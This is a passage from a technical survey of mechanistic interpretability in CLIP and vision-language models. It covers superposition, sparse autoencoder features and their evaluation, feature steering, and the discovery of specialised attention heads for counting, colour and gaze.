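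They also leave out interactions between neurons. A neuron's output can change whether a neuron in a later layer fires, and a sum of separate contributions can't represent this. One suggested example is a neuron that writes towards "dog", which might stay inactive when another writes towards "frog". The ResNet method covers only the last layer, so it has no later neurons to consider, but it doesn't explain how earlier layers produce that layer's activations.

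*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) estimates some of these links. It approximates how much an earlier neuron changes a later one by averaging gradients over ten steps, which is much faster than ablating every neuron in turn. For each class in each visual style, it keeps the most important 10% of neurons per layer and the three strongest inputs to each. It finds that quick line drawings share the fewest of these neurons with the other styles. The links have no text labels, so they show which earlier neurons affect which later ones but not what information passes between them.

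## Learning sparse features when neurons mix several properties

If CLIP's neurons mix concepts, researchers can look for other directions in the activations that each respond to one concept. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn such directions, called features, from unlabeled activations. SAE features are often easier to name than neurons, but many have little measurable influence on the model's output.

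### How a layer can hold more properties than it has neurons

A layer that stores 768 numbers per token can have at most 768 directions at right angles to one another. Photographs can show far more than 768 kinds of thing, though each photograph shows only a few. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents each property with its own direction, and these directions overlap slightly. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) call this a leading explanation for polysemantic components, which respond to several properties.

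Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three properties. Their directions could be 120 degrees apart, with "red" at $(1, 0)$, "round" at $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and "striped" at $(-0.5, -0.87)$. An object with a stripe strength of 2 then gives the vector $(-1, -1.73)$. Its dot products with the three directions are −1 for "red", −1 for "round" and 2 for "striped", so a later layer that ignores negative values would correctly detect only stripes. The individual neurons are harder to interpret, because the first is positive for red and negative for the other two properties, while the second is positive for round and negative for striped.

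For an object that is both red and round, the two vectors add up to $(1, 1.73)$, and the dot products are 1, 1 and −2. Both properties are still detectable, but at half strength. If all three properties are present, the vectors cancel out and the layer stores nothing. Superposition therefore works only when few of the stored properties occur together.

Real layers have many more dimensions. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.04$, so thousands of properties can each have a direction that barely overlaps with any other. But the interference adds up to roughly $\sqrt{m/768}$ when $m$ properties of equal strength are present, which is 0.16 for 20 properties and 0.81 for 500.

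### Encoder, sparsity rule and dictionary

An SAE tries to recover the overlapping directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of numbers $f$, and its decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and $b$ is a learned offset. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ form the dictionary, which has one direction per feature, and $f_j$ is the activation of feature $j$. In the simplest version, training minimises

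$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |f_j|$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction loss. The sum is a sparsity penalty that pushes most activations to zero, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

If the SAE uses the three directions from the example as both encoder and dictionary, with $b = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the activations for the striped object are $(0, 0, 2)$. The reconstruction is exact, so the loss is just the penalty of 0.2. For the red, round object, the activations are $(1, 1, 0)$, so the right features are active, but too weakly. The reconstruction is $(0.5, 0.87)$, half the true vector, which gives a squared error of 1 and a total loss of 1.2.

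The sparsity penalty also shrinks activations, and it can leave "dead" features that never fire. Top-k SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations for each input, setting the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch rather than to each input, so a complicated image can use more features than a plain one. Matryoshka SAEs also require the early parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own, which is meant to produce a hierarchy of features.

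None of these rules guarantees one feature per property. Suppose a dataset contains only red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, and the layer stores the two colours and two shapes in four perpendicular directions. An SAE with four features could learn the two colours and two shapes, using two features per image, or the four combinations, using one per image. Both dictionaries reconstruct every image perfectly. If each property has a strength of 1, the activations sum to 2 for separate properties but only to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ for combinations, so the penalty favours combinations. A Top-k SAE with $k = 2$ has the same loss either way. Real photographs contain too many combinations of colour and shape for each to have its own feature, which favours separate features, but common combinations may still get one.

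### Giving a feature its name

Features come without names, so researchers label them with the methods they use for neurons, such as inspecting the top images or running CLIP-Dissect. They can also start from a property and search for its features. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, divide images into a set $D_A$ that has the property and a set $D_{\bar{A}}$ that lacks it, and select every feature whose average activation differs by more than a threshold $\tau$:

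$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_A}[f_j(x)] > \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\bar{A}}}[f_j(x)] + \tau$$

For written text, the two sets contain the same photographs, with words added to one copy of each, so only the added text can explain a difference. For blond hair, the sets contain different people, and most of the blond people may be women, so a feature selected for "blond" could partly encode gender.

### How much the images for one feature have in common

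The most detailed measurements of whether features stand for single concepts come from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. The researchers trained SAEs on ImageNet activations from five points in a CLIP ViT-L/14, with dictionaries between 1 and 64 times as wide as the layer. Their monosemanticity score is the activation-weighted average similarity of image pairs:

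$$\text{MS}_k = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

Here $a_n$ is the feature's activation on image $n$, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of two images according to DINOv2. (The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. That could not give the reported scores near 1 for features that fire on few images.)

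To test the score, they showed 71 people the top 16 images for each of two neurons and asked which set was more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 such questions, the majority answer agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the two neurons' scores were within 0.1 of each other and 94% when they differed by 0.8 or more.

In layer 22, the best original neuron scored 0.01, while the best feature scored 0.66 in a BatchTopK SAE of the same width and 1.00 in one 64 times as wide. Best scores can overstate the improvement, because a feature that fires on just two nearly identical pictures also scores almost 1, and a wider dictionary is more likely to contain one. A comparison of all features at the model's output is more convincing. About 90% of the features in a Matryoshka SAE of the original width scored higher than the original neurons. Scores across the dictionary rose as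 the width increased to four times the original, then fell at greater widths.

The original neurons are a weak baseline, though. They are the individual coordinates of the class token, and no non-linearity acts on each coordinate separately, so there is little reason for a property to correspond to one of them. MLP neurons would be a fairer comparison.

Selecting SAEs by this score could also favour narrow object features over features for colour or number. A feature for one breed of dog would score high, while one that fires for everything red would score low because it would group cars, apples and dresses, whose DINOv2 embeddings are dissimilar.

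### Steering a generative model through CLIP

The same researchers inserted an SAE between the CLIP encoder and the language model in LLaVA-1.5. They set one feature to a fixed value $\alpha$ on every image token and passed the decoded result to the language model, without changing either network. Given a white image and a request for a love poem, LLaVA wrote more and more about pencils as they increased a "pencil" feature. With a "knife" feature set to negative values, it first described the knives on a cutting board as wooden utensils and then left them out, while still mentioning the strawberries. A negative value adds the reverse of the feature's direction to every token, so it does more than remove the feature.

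In a larger test, they set each of 1,000 features to 100 in turn and asked for a one-word description of the white image. They then measured the CLIP similarity between the answer and the images that most activate the feature. The similarity averaged 0.212 without steering and 0.259 with it. Random pairs of an image and a class name averaged 0.185 and correct pairs averaged 0.283, so steering moved the average from 28% to 76% of the way between random and correct. With ordinary photographs instead of the white image, the similarity rose from 0.211 to 0.263.

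This is strong evidence that many features can change a generative model's output. It doesn't show that the model normally relies on them, because no real picture activates one feature at the same high value on every patch.

### How many features can steer CLIP itself

Joseph and colleagues measured steering in CLIP ViT-B/32 using SAEs with 49,152 features. They set a feature to a high value and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Their steerability score is based on the squared changes in probability. If steering moves all the probability evenly onto $n$ words, the score is about $1/n$, so their threshold of 0.10 corresponds to at most ten words.

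Of 12,000 features sampled from the last layer, 1,322 (11%) passed the threshold. About 100, including a "dragon" feature, moved all the probability to a single word. A high score doesn't guarantee a single concept, since a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally would score about 0.5. Little or no computation follows the last layer, and at the strength used, the feature's direction outweighs everything else in the vector. So for last-layer features, the score mainly measures how close the direction is to a few words in the shared image-text space, much as TextSpan does for heads.

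Joseph and colleagues also compared SAE features with neurons. A quarter of the features gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, while a quarter of the neurons gave access to about 50. But the SAE has 64 times as many features as the layer has neurons (768), so this works out to about one word for every 22 features, compared with one for every four neurons. The SAE's advantage comes from its larger number of features, since the share of steerable components was similar for both.

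Removing features gives more direct evidence that CLIP uses them. To defend against typographic attacks, Joseph and colleagues selected features that respond to added text, included others with similar directions, and set all 495 to zero in the last layer. ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 points. The table compares this method's accuracy on three sets of attacked images with that of Defense-Prefix, an existing method that adds a learned token to the text prompt.

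| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| 495 SAE features removed | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

The 25-point gain on the last set is large, and the small drop on ImageNet suggests that the removed features mostly concern text. Joseph and colleagues don't report results for removing 495 random features in this test. Random removal seems unlikely to improve accuracy so much, but the control would have been easy to run.

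They did use removal of random features as a control when they removed features for spurious cues. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task was to classify gender without relying on blond hair. Removing "blond" features raised worst-group accuracy from 77.78% to 81.11% in the best layers, while removing random features left it almost unchanged. All the published worst-group figures for CelebA are multiples of 1/180, which suggests that the group had 180 pictures and that six more were classified correctly. On Waterbirds, where backgrounds mislead the model about the type of bird, worst-group accuracy rose only from 22.43% to 24.61%. When they allowed losses of up to 4% in other groups, the best results were 86.67% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds. These figures come from the best of many combinations of layer and SAE, so they probably overstate what a combination chosen in advance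 would achieve.

Stevens and colleagues also test hypotheses about features by changing them. They argued in 2025 that researchers should validate interpretations of vision models with controlled experiments. They use SAE features to propose what a model responds to, then edit the activations to test the proposal.

### Adding the concepts that an SAE misses

A feature can have a clear meaning and still be useless for steering. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) scored all 65,536 features of a CLIP SAE for interpretability and steerability. The interpretability score measures how well a feature matches its CLIP-Dissect label. To score steerability, they set the feature to a high value, had LLaVA describe a white image in one word, and compared the answer with the label. They then split the features into those above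 and below the average on each score.

| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low interpretability | 36.26% | 25.03% |
| High interpretability | 19.87% | 18.84% |

The table shows that interpretability and steerability are almost unrelated. 38.7% of features are above average for interpretability, 43.9% for steerability, and 18.84% for both, which is close to the 17.0% expected if the two were independent. Knowing that a feature has a clear label therefore doesn't help much in predicting whether it can steer the model. Kulkarni and colleagues also conclude that most features are of little practical use. The numbers don't quite support this, because dividing at the average would put many features in the "low" groups even if all of them were excellent.

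Of the 1,197 concepts in Broden, 96.3% were the label of at least one SAE feature. The share was 55.3% for a list of 7,827 concepts related to ImageNet and 28.0% for 20,000 common English words. Some of the gaps may be harmless, because many common words have no visual meaning. CLIP-Dissect also gives each feature only its best match, so a word can be missing because a synonym fitted slightly better.

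Their alternative, the concept-bottleneck SAE, deletes the features with the lowest combined scores and adds new ones for concepts that the user specifies. The remaining features stay fixed while the new ones are trained to fill the gaps that the deletions leave in the reconstruction, match the chosen concepts, and make steering effective. Kulkarni and colleagues report average gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability across LLaVA models and an image generator. Some of this may come from the deletions, since removing the lowest-scoring features raises the average by itself. For someone who needs a feature for a particular property, being able to specify it is probably more valuable than the gain in average scores. The drawback is that the SAE no longer shows which concepts CLIP separates on its own.

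### Building sparsity into CLIP

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) train a new CLIP model whose output is already sparse, so they don't need a separate autoencoder. They widen the final projection from 768 numbers to 55,296 and apply a ReLU, keeping CLIP's usual contrastive loss. The ReLU leaves no negative numbers, so two outputs can have a similarity of zero only if no feature is active in both. Training therefore pushes mismatched images and captions toward different features. In small experiments, widening the output improved accuracy only with the ReLU.

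They trained a ViT-L/14 on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. In the main version, about 0.66% of the features are active at a time.

| Test | Ordinary CLIP | Sparse CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| Average of six classification sets, including ImageNet | 75.1% | 75.6% |
| Finding the image for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% |
| Finding the caption for an image | 62.7% | 59.9% |

A model with sparse features can still classify images well, although some of the accuracy may come from the wider projection, which adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters. Qin and colleagues suggest that retrieval is worse because the model focuses on the main subject of an image, while captions often mention several subjects. If so, the model may represent the properties of small or secondary objects less well.

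Texts and images activate the same features, so you can name a feature by running a list of words through the text encoder and picking the words that activate it most. A "British" feature responds to pictures of British currency, buildings and food, and among words, mostly to the names of cities. Earlier SAEs on CLIP's shared image-text space mainly learned features that responded only to images or only to text.

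Qin and colleagues also found that the images for each feature were more alike than those for two published CLIP SAEs. On ImageNet, the average similarity was 0.559 for a sparser version of their model and about 0.52 for the SAEs, against a baseline of 0.485 for the dataset. The difference is modest and may not come from the training method alone, because at least one of the SAEs belongs to a smaller CLIP model. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that results for Sparse CLIP don't directly explain existing CLIP models. Auditing a model already in use still requires an SAE or another method that works after training.

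### Whether a feature depends on context

A feature labelled "dog" might respond to the whole animal or to a patch of fur. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) call this difference information scope. To measure it, they cut two overlapping crops from an image, shifted by one patch in each direction. The patches in the overlap have identical pixels in both crops, but their positions and some of their surroundings differ. If a feature depends only on local content, it should activate on the same content in both crops.

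The Contextual Dependency Score compares the feature's two activation maps on the overlap, after scaling each to sum to 1:

$$\text{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{K \cdot D}\sum_{m=1}^{K} \text{EMD}\big(M^{(m)}_{j,1},\, M^{(m)}_{j,2}\big)$$

Here $M^{(m)}_{j,1}$ and $M^{(m)}_{j,2}$ are the maps for image $m$, and $K$ is the number of top images, five in the experiments. EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the least total movement needed to turn one map into the other, and $D$ is the diagonal of the overlap. In ViT-L/14 the overlap has 15 × 15 patches, so $D = 15\sqrt{2} \approx 21.2$. A feature that fires on one patch gets $3/21.2 \approx 0.14$ if it moves three patches sideways and 0 if it stays on the same content.

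Most features in three CLIP models had low scores, but there were also separate clusters of features with high scores. Ro and colleagues removed each group in turn and trained simple classifiers on what was left. They report that low-scoring features mainly carry fine spatial detail, while high-scoring ones mainly carry information about the whole scene.

The score is useful because it can separate features with the same label. But it measures whether activations move between the two crops, which isn't quite the same as how much of the image they depend on. A "beach" feature that fires equally on every patch would have the same flat map in both crops and score 0, even if it depended on the whole image.

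### Three objections to SAE features

An SAE explains only the part of the activation that it reconstructs, and the rest could contain the property a researcher is looking for. In the monosemanticity study, an SAE with 20 active features captured 66.8% of the variance, and one with 50 captured 74.9%. When Qin and colleagues replaced the output of a ViT-B/32 with an SAE's reconstruction, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 68.8% to 67.5%. Accuracy on flower species, which requires finer distinctions, fell more, from 73.3% to 69.5%. But this SAE used 916 features for an average ImageNet image, more than the 768 numbers in the original vector, so these results are weak evidence about SAEs that use only 20 or 50.

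A better reply, from Jacquier and colleagues, is that the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction can be improved. They penalized activations that the Top-k rule is about to discard, which encourages each feature to fire only where it matters. The table shows the results for CLIP on ImageNet.

| Active features | Variance explained, before / after | Mean monosemanticity, before / after |
|---|---|---|
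| 32 | 77.5% / 77.4% | 0.498 / 0.526 |
| 64 | 82.4% / 82.4% | 0.464 / 0.505 |
| 128 | 87.3% / 87.4% | 0.424 / 0.444 |

The features become more coherent at almost no cost to reconstruction, though an eighth or more of the variance is still unexplained.

Another objection is that a new training run may produce different features. In the example with squares and circles, two dictionaries can fit equally well, and the random starting weights may determine which one the SAE learns. Jacquier and colleagues average their results over three runs, but stable average scores don't show that the runs produce the same features. Anyone who treats a feature as part of CLIP should check that it reappears when the SAE is retrained.

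SAE features can also lose their meaning when CLIP is fine-tuned. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) applied an SAE from the original CLIP to a fine-tuned version. The unexplained share of the variance rose from 0.22 to 1.28 (above 1, the reconstruction is worse than none), and only 19% of the active features stayed the same. When fine-tuning included a penalty on changes to CLIP's output, the unexplained share was 0.23 and 67% of the active features stayed the same. An SAE can therefore remain usable after fine-tuning, but only if the fine-tuning limits how far the representations move.

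For explaining a model's behaviour, the most serious problem with sparse features is that many activate without affecting the output. Joseph and colleagues found that nearly nine in ten of the features they sampled failed their steerability test. They note that some of these may work only in combination with others, or may represent something missing from the vocabulary. One feature, for instance, promoted "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground" together rather than any one of them.

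Removal experiments show that some single features are necessary for particular judgements. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* studied features in the language part of three generative models, removing one feature's direction at a time from every layer at the text tokens. Removing the leading features linked to spatial relations lowered accuracy on questions about those relations by 6 to 31 points, but changed accuracy on relations such as "wears" or "made of" by less than three points. These features had the largest drops in sets of several hundred or more candidates, and each was tested on the images that activate it most, so a typical feature may matter much less.

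## Finding specialised heads and neurons in models that generate text

CLIP's heads are easy to label because their outputs lie in a space where each sentence corresponds to a direction. A generative vision-language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the nearest equivalent is a direction for each token. To predict the next token, the model multiplies its final vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix, which has one row $u_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary. The resulting logits determine the tokens' probabilities. The final vector is the sum of what all the components have written at that position, so a head that writes $h$ there adds $u_t \cdot h$ to the logit of token $t$, if we ignore the final normalisation.

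This calculation misses much of the visual processing. The image enters the language model as hundreds of separate tokens, and heads have to carry information from those tokens to the position of the answer. A head that does this in a middle layer may write nothing that resembles a word. A large contribution to "red" also doesn't show that the head responds to the picture, since a mention of a fire engine in the prompt could have the same effect. Researchers have scored heads in several other ways, and these methods often select different heads.

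### From image tokens to the answer

Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, traced the path of a number through Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They made 100 pairs of pictures of black dots. The pictures in each pair differed in the number of dots but otherwise had the same layout. They ran the model on one picture while copying in part of its internal state from its run on the other (activation patching), and counted how often the answer switched to the other picture's number. If the answer switches from "three" to "five", the copied part must have carried the number or something that determines it, whereas mean-ablation would show only that the answer got worse.

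Before layer 15, copying the image tokens had a large and stable effect. From layer 15 on, their effect fell sharply and the effect of the last prompt token rose, peaking at layer 23. The question tokens had little effect at any layer. When Che and colleagues multiplied the last position's vector by the unembedding matrix at each layer, the correct number entered the ten highest-scoring words between layers 19 and 26, and ranked first by layers 27 and 28. A head in layer 17 could therefore be essential for counting without directly contributing to the score of any number word.

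### Heads that write words for a property

*Head Pursuit* starts from a list of words for one property, such as colour names, and measures how much of each head's output those words can account for. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run a set of images through the model and average each head's output over the image patches. This gives one row per image in a matrix $H$.
2. For every word in the list, add up the absolute values of its dot products with all the rows, and select the word with the highest total.
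3. Fit the rows as well as possible with the words selected so far, subtract the fit, and repeat step 2 on what is left, typically for 50 rounds.
4. Score the head by the share of its variance that the selected words explain.

TextSpan searches CLIP in much the same way, but with whole sentences and without fixing the property in advance.

In the first TextSpan example, "red" explained 90% of the variance in a head's output and "round" explained the other 10%. That head would score 0.9 for a colour list containing only "red" and 0.1 for a shape list containing only "round".

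To test the ranking, the researchers multiplied the outputs of the highest-scoring heads by a factor $\alpha$ while LLaVA wrote captions for Flickr30k, a set of everyday photographs. With $\alpha = -1$ on 16 heads, colour words almost disappeared. For example, a caption about a dachshund in a pink sweater lost the word "pink" but otherwise stayed the same. The captions kept more than 80% of their original score on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions. With $\alpha = 5$ on 32 heads, colour words became over 60% more common. The same interventions worked for words about feelings and quantities. The experiments had good controls, which were ten random sets of heads with the same number from each layer as the selected set and none of the selected heads.

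However, reversing the sign of the heads' output makes them suppress colour words instead of just removing their contribution, much like setting an SAE feature to a negative value. The result shows that these heads can control LLaVA's use of colour words, but not that they are necessary for it.

It also leaves open whether the heads are involved in seeing. The same method found heads for numbers, months and nationalities in Mistral-7B, which handles only text, so LLaVA's language model could have had heads for colour words before it was trained on images. One could test this by reversing the colour heads and asking LLaVA whether the sweater is pink, which it can answer without using a colour word. If it still answered correctly, the heads would be involved in writing colour words but not in judging colour.

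The paper's classification experiments come closer to testing perception. Reversing the top 32 heads for a dataset's class names greatly lowered accuracy on all six datasets tested, while reversing random heads had much less effect. With 16 heads, this held for all the datasets except the texture one. Reversing heads selected for handwritten digits also lowered accuracy on house numbers and traffic signs. The researchers conclude that some heads help recognise numbers across different kinds of picture. That is plausible, but some traffic signs probably have numbers in their class names too, so the heads could again be handling the words.

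### Neurons that push toward a word

A neuron can be scored with the same arithmetic. If neuron $n$ has activation $a_n$ at the position of the answer and a fixed output vector $w_n$, its direct contribution to word $t$ is

$$s_{n,t} = a_n\,(u_t \cdot w_n)$$

With an activation of 4 and a dot product of 0.5, the neuron adds 2 to the word's logit, which multiplies the odds of that word by $e^2 \approx 7.4$. Ranking neurons by how much they add to the logit for "dog" finds those that promote the word when the picture shows a dog. Many would presumably also promote "dog" when the prompt describes one, so researchers need to test them on text-only prompts before calling them visual.

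One can also look for modality-specific neurons, which are active mainly on image tokens or mainly on text tokens. This can select very different neurons than contribution scores do, because a neuron that fires only on image tokens has zero activation at the answer position, and so a contribution score of zero, whatever it detects. Such a neuron can affect the answer only if later heads carry its output to that position, as with the second-order effects in CLIP.

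Whether a neuron fires on text as well as on image tokens matters for editing. Suppose someone changes a neuron's output vector from promoting "dog" to promoting "cat". If the neuron also fires on text, the edit will change answers about written descriptions of dogs. If it fires only on image tokens, answers to text-only questions will stay the same, but the new output has to pass through later heads, which may not process "cat" as intended. Any such edit needs both a test on text-only questions and a random control.

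High-scoring neurons in the last layers may be involved more in choosing words than in processing the image. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that the heads that read the image in Qwen3-VL models output a concept that doesn't depend on the language of the question. Other heads and the last MLP blocks then turn this concept into a word in that language.

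### Probing heads for kinds of reasoning

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, looked for heads that specialise in a type of task. They built a dataset called CogVision, using GPT-4.1 to break 1,409 questions about images into 5,744 smaller ones. Each smaller question is labelled with one of eight functions, and human annotators checked the labels. "Low-level visual reception" covers colour, shape, size, position and motion, while "high-level visual reception" covers objects and scenes. The other functions include recalling knowledge, mathematical reasoning and inference.

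For every head and every function, they trained a probe to tell whether the model was answering a question of that type. The probe's input was the head's output, averaged over the most important words of the answer. The probe's accuracy was the head's score for that function. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fewer than 7% of the heads scored above 90% for any function.

The probes identify the type of question, not the property in the picture. Answers to questions about colour tend to contain colour words, so a head that tracks the answer's vocabulary could score well without processing the image. Jiang and colleagues also gave each probe the average output of all heads in the layer, so a head could get a high score from information that only the other heads carry.

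Their interventions provide better evidence. They suppressed the top 10% of heads for a function by multiplying the heads' outputs by 0.001, and compared this with suppressing the same number of random heads. On low-level visual questions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 71.0% correctly with random heads suppressed and 12.9% with the selected heads suppressed, as judged by a language model. The difference was much smaller in some other models. On high-level visual questions, a small Gemma model scored 67.6% on their automatic accuracy measure with random heads suppressed and 63.5% with the selected heads suppressed.

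Some of the drops may have been so large because the model could no longer write a coherent answer. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for example, fell to 0% on mathematical reasoning. Jiang and colleagues found that suppressing the heads for the relevant function did more damage than suppressing heads for another function, which is evidence of some specialisation. But their random heads matched the selected ones in number and not by layer, so the comparison with random heads may exaggerate how much each function depends on its heads.

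### Heads that carry a count

Che and colleagues also patched single heads, using their pairs of dot pictures. A head counted as important if copying its output changed the difference between the logits of the two numbers by more than 0.05 in the expected direction. Of the 784 heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 43 (5.5%) met this criterion.

To find out what these heads write, they introduced HeadLens. It takes one head's contribution to the residual stream, applies a learned map that translates vectors from that layer into the form they would have at the end of the network, and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix. The highest-scoring words describe the head. Combined with the head's attention to the image, this separates several roles:

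| Role | Where | Attention and decoded words |
|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | Mostly layer 1 | Attend to the objects; words for colour and shape |
| Cross-modal routing | Mostly layers 18–24 | Attend to the image; number words |
| Counting aggregation | Late layers | Attend little to the image; number words |

The routing heads lie in about the same layers where the number moves from the image tokens to the last prompt token. This is the best evidence for calling them routing heads, because the two experiments measured different things.

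According to Che and colleagues, one further head detects whether any object is present and another detects how difficult the counting is. The evidence for the difficulty head is weak. Its output decodes to words such as "unnecessary" when there is one dot and "difficult" when there are many, but this would also happen if the head responded to the number of dots. Some of the decoded words may also come from the decoding method rather than the head, because the learned map $Az + b$ uses the same offset $b$ for every head in a layer.

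They then used these results to improve the model. They fine-tuned it on 8,000 pictures of dots and polygons, trained the layers with the most grounding and routing heads to focus their attention on the objects, and sharpened the attention of the counting heads. The table shows how much each step helped on two sets of more realistic pictures.

| Training | Generated photographs | PixMo-Count |
|---|---|---|
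| None | 73.5% | 58.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 79.8% | 61.7% |
| With attention focused on objects | 82.3% | 63.3% |
| With sharpened heads as well | 84.8% | 64.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for a little over half of the gain on each set. The rest is consistent with the proposed roles, but to credit the choice of heads, one would need to show that applying the same treatment to random heads and layers yields a smaller gain.

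Che and colleagues also compared tasks by mean-ablating each head and listing the 20 heads whose ablation hurt each task most. The overlap between two lists, measured as the number of heads on both divided by the number on either, was above 33% for counting and several reasoning tasks. Colour recognition shared few heads with any other task. Colour may therefore depend on a more separate set of heads than number does, at least in this model.

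### Heads that attend to the region being described

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, looked for heads whose attention follows the part of the image that the model is describing. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B comic strips with six panels and asked about each panel in turn. For each head they measured $A_{k,j}$, the attention from the last prompt token to panel $j$ when the question was about panel $k$, and averaged it over 500 strips. The gaze score is the average attention to the correct panel:

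$$\text{GazeScore} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

The gaze heads are the top 100 of the model's 1,152 heads, mostly in layers 20 to 28. When the model described a whole strip without further questions, their attention moved from panel to panel along with the text, but the attention of 100 random heads did not.

Gandikota and Bau then forced the gaze heads to attend to one panel. Before the softmax, they added a large number to the attention scores for that panel's tokens and subtracted it from the scores for the other panels. When asked for the main event in the strip, the model described the chosen panel in 83.1% of cases, compared with 16.7% by chance. Forcing random heads didn't redirect the answer, and forcing all 1,152 heads produced nonsense. When they changed the target panel every 50 tokens, the model finished its current description within a few tokens and moved on to the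 new panel. They report similar results for regions in ordinary photographs and for models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, although some model families had no comparable heads.

A gaze head is specific to a location, not to a property such as colour. Like the invented head that marks where the toy car is, it can determine which object's colour the model reports without holding any colour information.

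*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) describes visual retrieval heads, which Park and colleagues identified in 2026 with nearly the same score but different settings. Park and colleagues used questions that name an object, such as "Find the truck.", and measured attention from the question's tokens or the answer's tokens. They tested the heads by masking, which stops the heads from attending to the image, while Gandikota and Bau tested their gaze heads by steering. Each study compared its heads with only one random set, so the results provide little evidence about whether gaze heads and retrieval heads are the same.

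### One score with twelve settings

Kadir and Sonntag wrote both scores as versions of one formula:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\; \operatorname*{mean}_{q \in Q_n}\; a_h(q, T_n)$$

Here $T_n$ is the target region in example $n$ of $N$, $a_h(q, T_n)$ is the total attention that head $h$ sends from token $q$ to that region, and $Q_n$ is the set of tokens whose attention the researcher measures. Suppose a head's attention to the truck is 0.05 from "Find", 0.05 from "the", 0.50 from "truck" and 0.02 from the last prompt token. Averaging over the three question tokens gives the head a score of 0.20, while using only the last prompt token gives it 0.02. The choice of $Q_n$ can therefore move a head from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom.

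They selected the top 100 heads of Qwen3-VL-8B in each of 12 settings, which combined two kinds of question, three choices of $Q_n$ and two sets of images. The questions either gave a panel's position in the strip or named an object. The choices of $Q_n$ took attention from the last prompt token, the question or the generated answer. The images were comic panels or photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes.

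| What changes between two settings | Heads in both top 100s, median (range) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (two random halves of the same data) | 96–99 (range only) |
| The images | 84 (78–91) |
| The kind of question | 55 (35–79) |
| The tokens whose attention is read | 49 (36–79) |

When the two published methods were run in their original settings, their lists of the top 20 heads had only two heads in common. Sampling error can't explain such differences, because two halves of the same data give almost the same heads. A phrase such as "the heads that look at the relevant region" therefore doesn't refer to a definite set, even within one model.

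### Steering and masking the same heads

Kadir and Sonntag ran the same two tests on all 12 sets. To test steering, they arranged four photographs in a grid and asked a multiple-choice question about them. They forced the heads to attend first to the photograph with the correct answer, then to one with a wrong answer. The steering score is the probability of the correct choice in the first case minus its probability in the second. They read these probabilities directly, so no language model had to judge free text.

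To measure necessity, they asked the model which of four things a photograph showed and masked the heads' attention to the whole image. The necessity score is the resulting drop in the probability of the correct choice, minus the drop when the photograph shows none of the four. In practice the second drop was close to zero, so the score is roughly equal to the first.

Every set had at least 20 random controls with the same number of heads from each layer. The table gives the controls' average steering score but omits their average necessity score, which was within 0.005 of zero in every setting.

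| Discovery question and source of attention | Images | Steering, selected heads | Steering, random heads | Necessity, selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, last token | Comics | −0.003 | −0.039 | −0.009 |
| Position, last token | COCO | 0.159 | 0.092 | −0.002 |
| Object, last token | Comics | −0.303 | 0.303 | 0.002 |
| Object, last token | COCO | −0.132 | 0.257 | −0.002 |
| Position, answer | Comics | 0.033 | −0.079 | 0.017 |
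| Position, answer | COCO | 0.073 | 0.025 | 0.038 |
| Object, answer | Comics | 0.078 | 0.173 | 0.030 |
| Object, answer | COCO | 0.102 | 0.084 | 0.010 |
| Position, question | Comics | 0.139 | 0.061 | 0.043 |
| Position, question | COCO | 0.169 | −0.056 | 0.036 |
| Object, question | Comics | 0.173 | −0.086 | 0.116 |
| Object, question | COCO | 0.148 | 0.147 | 0.126 |

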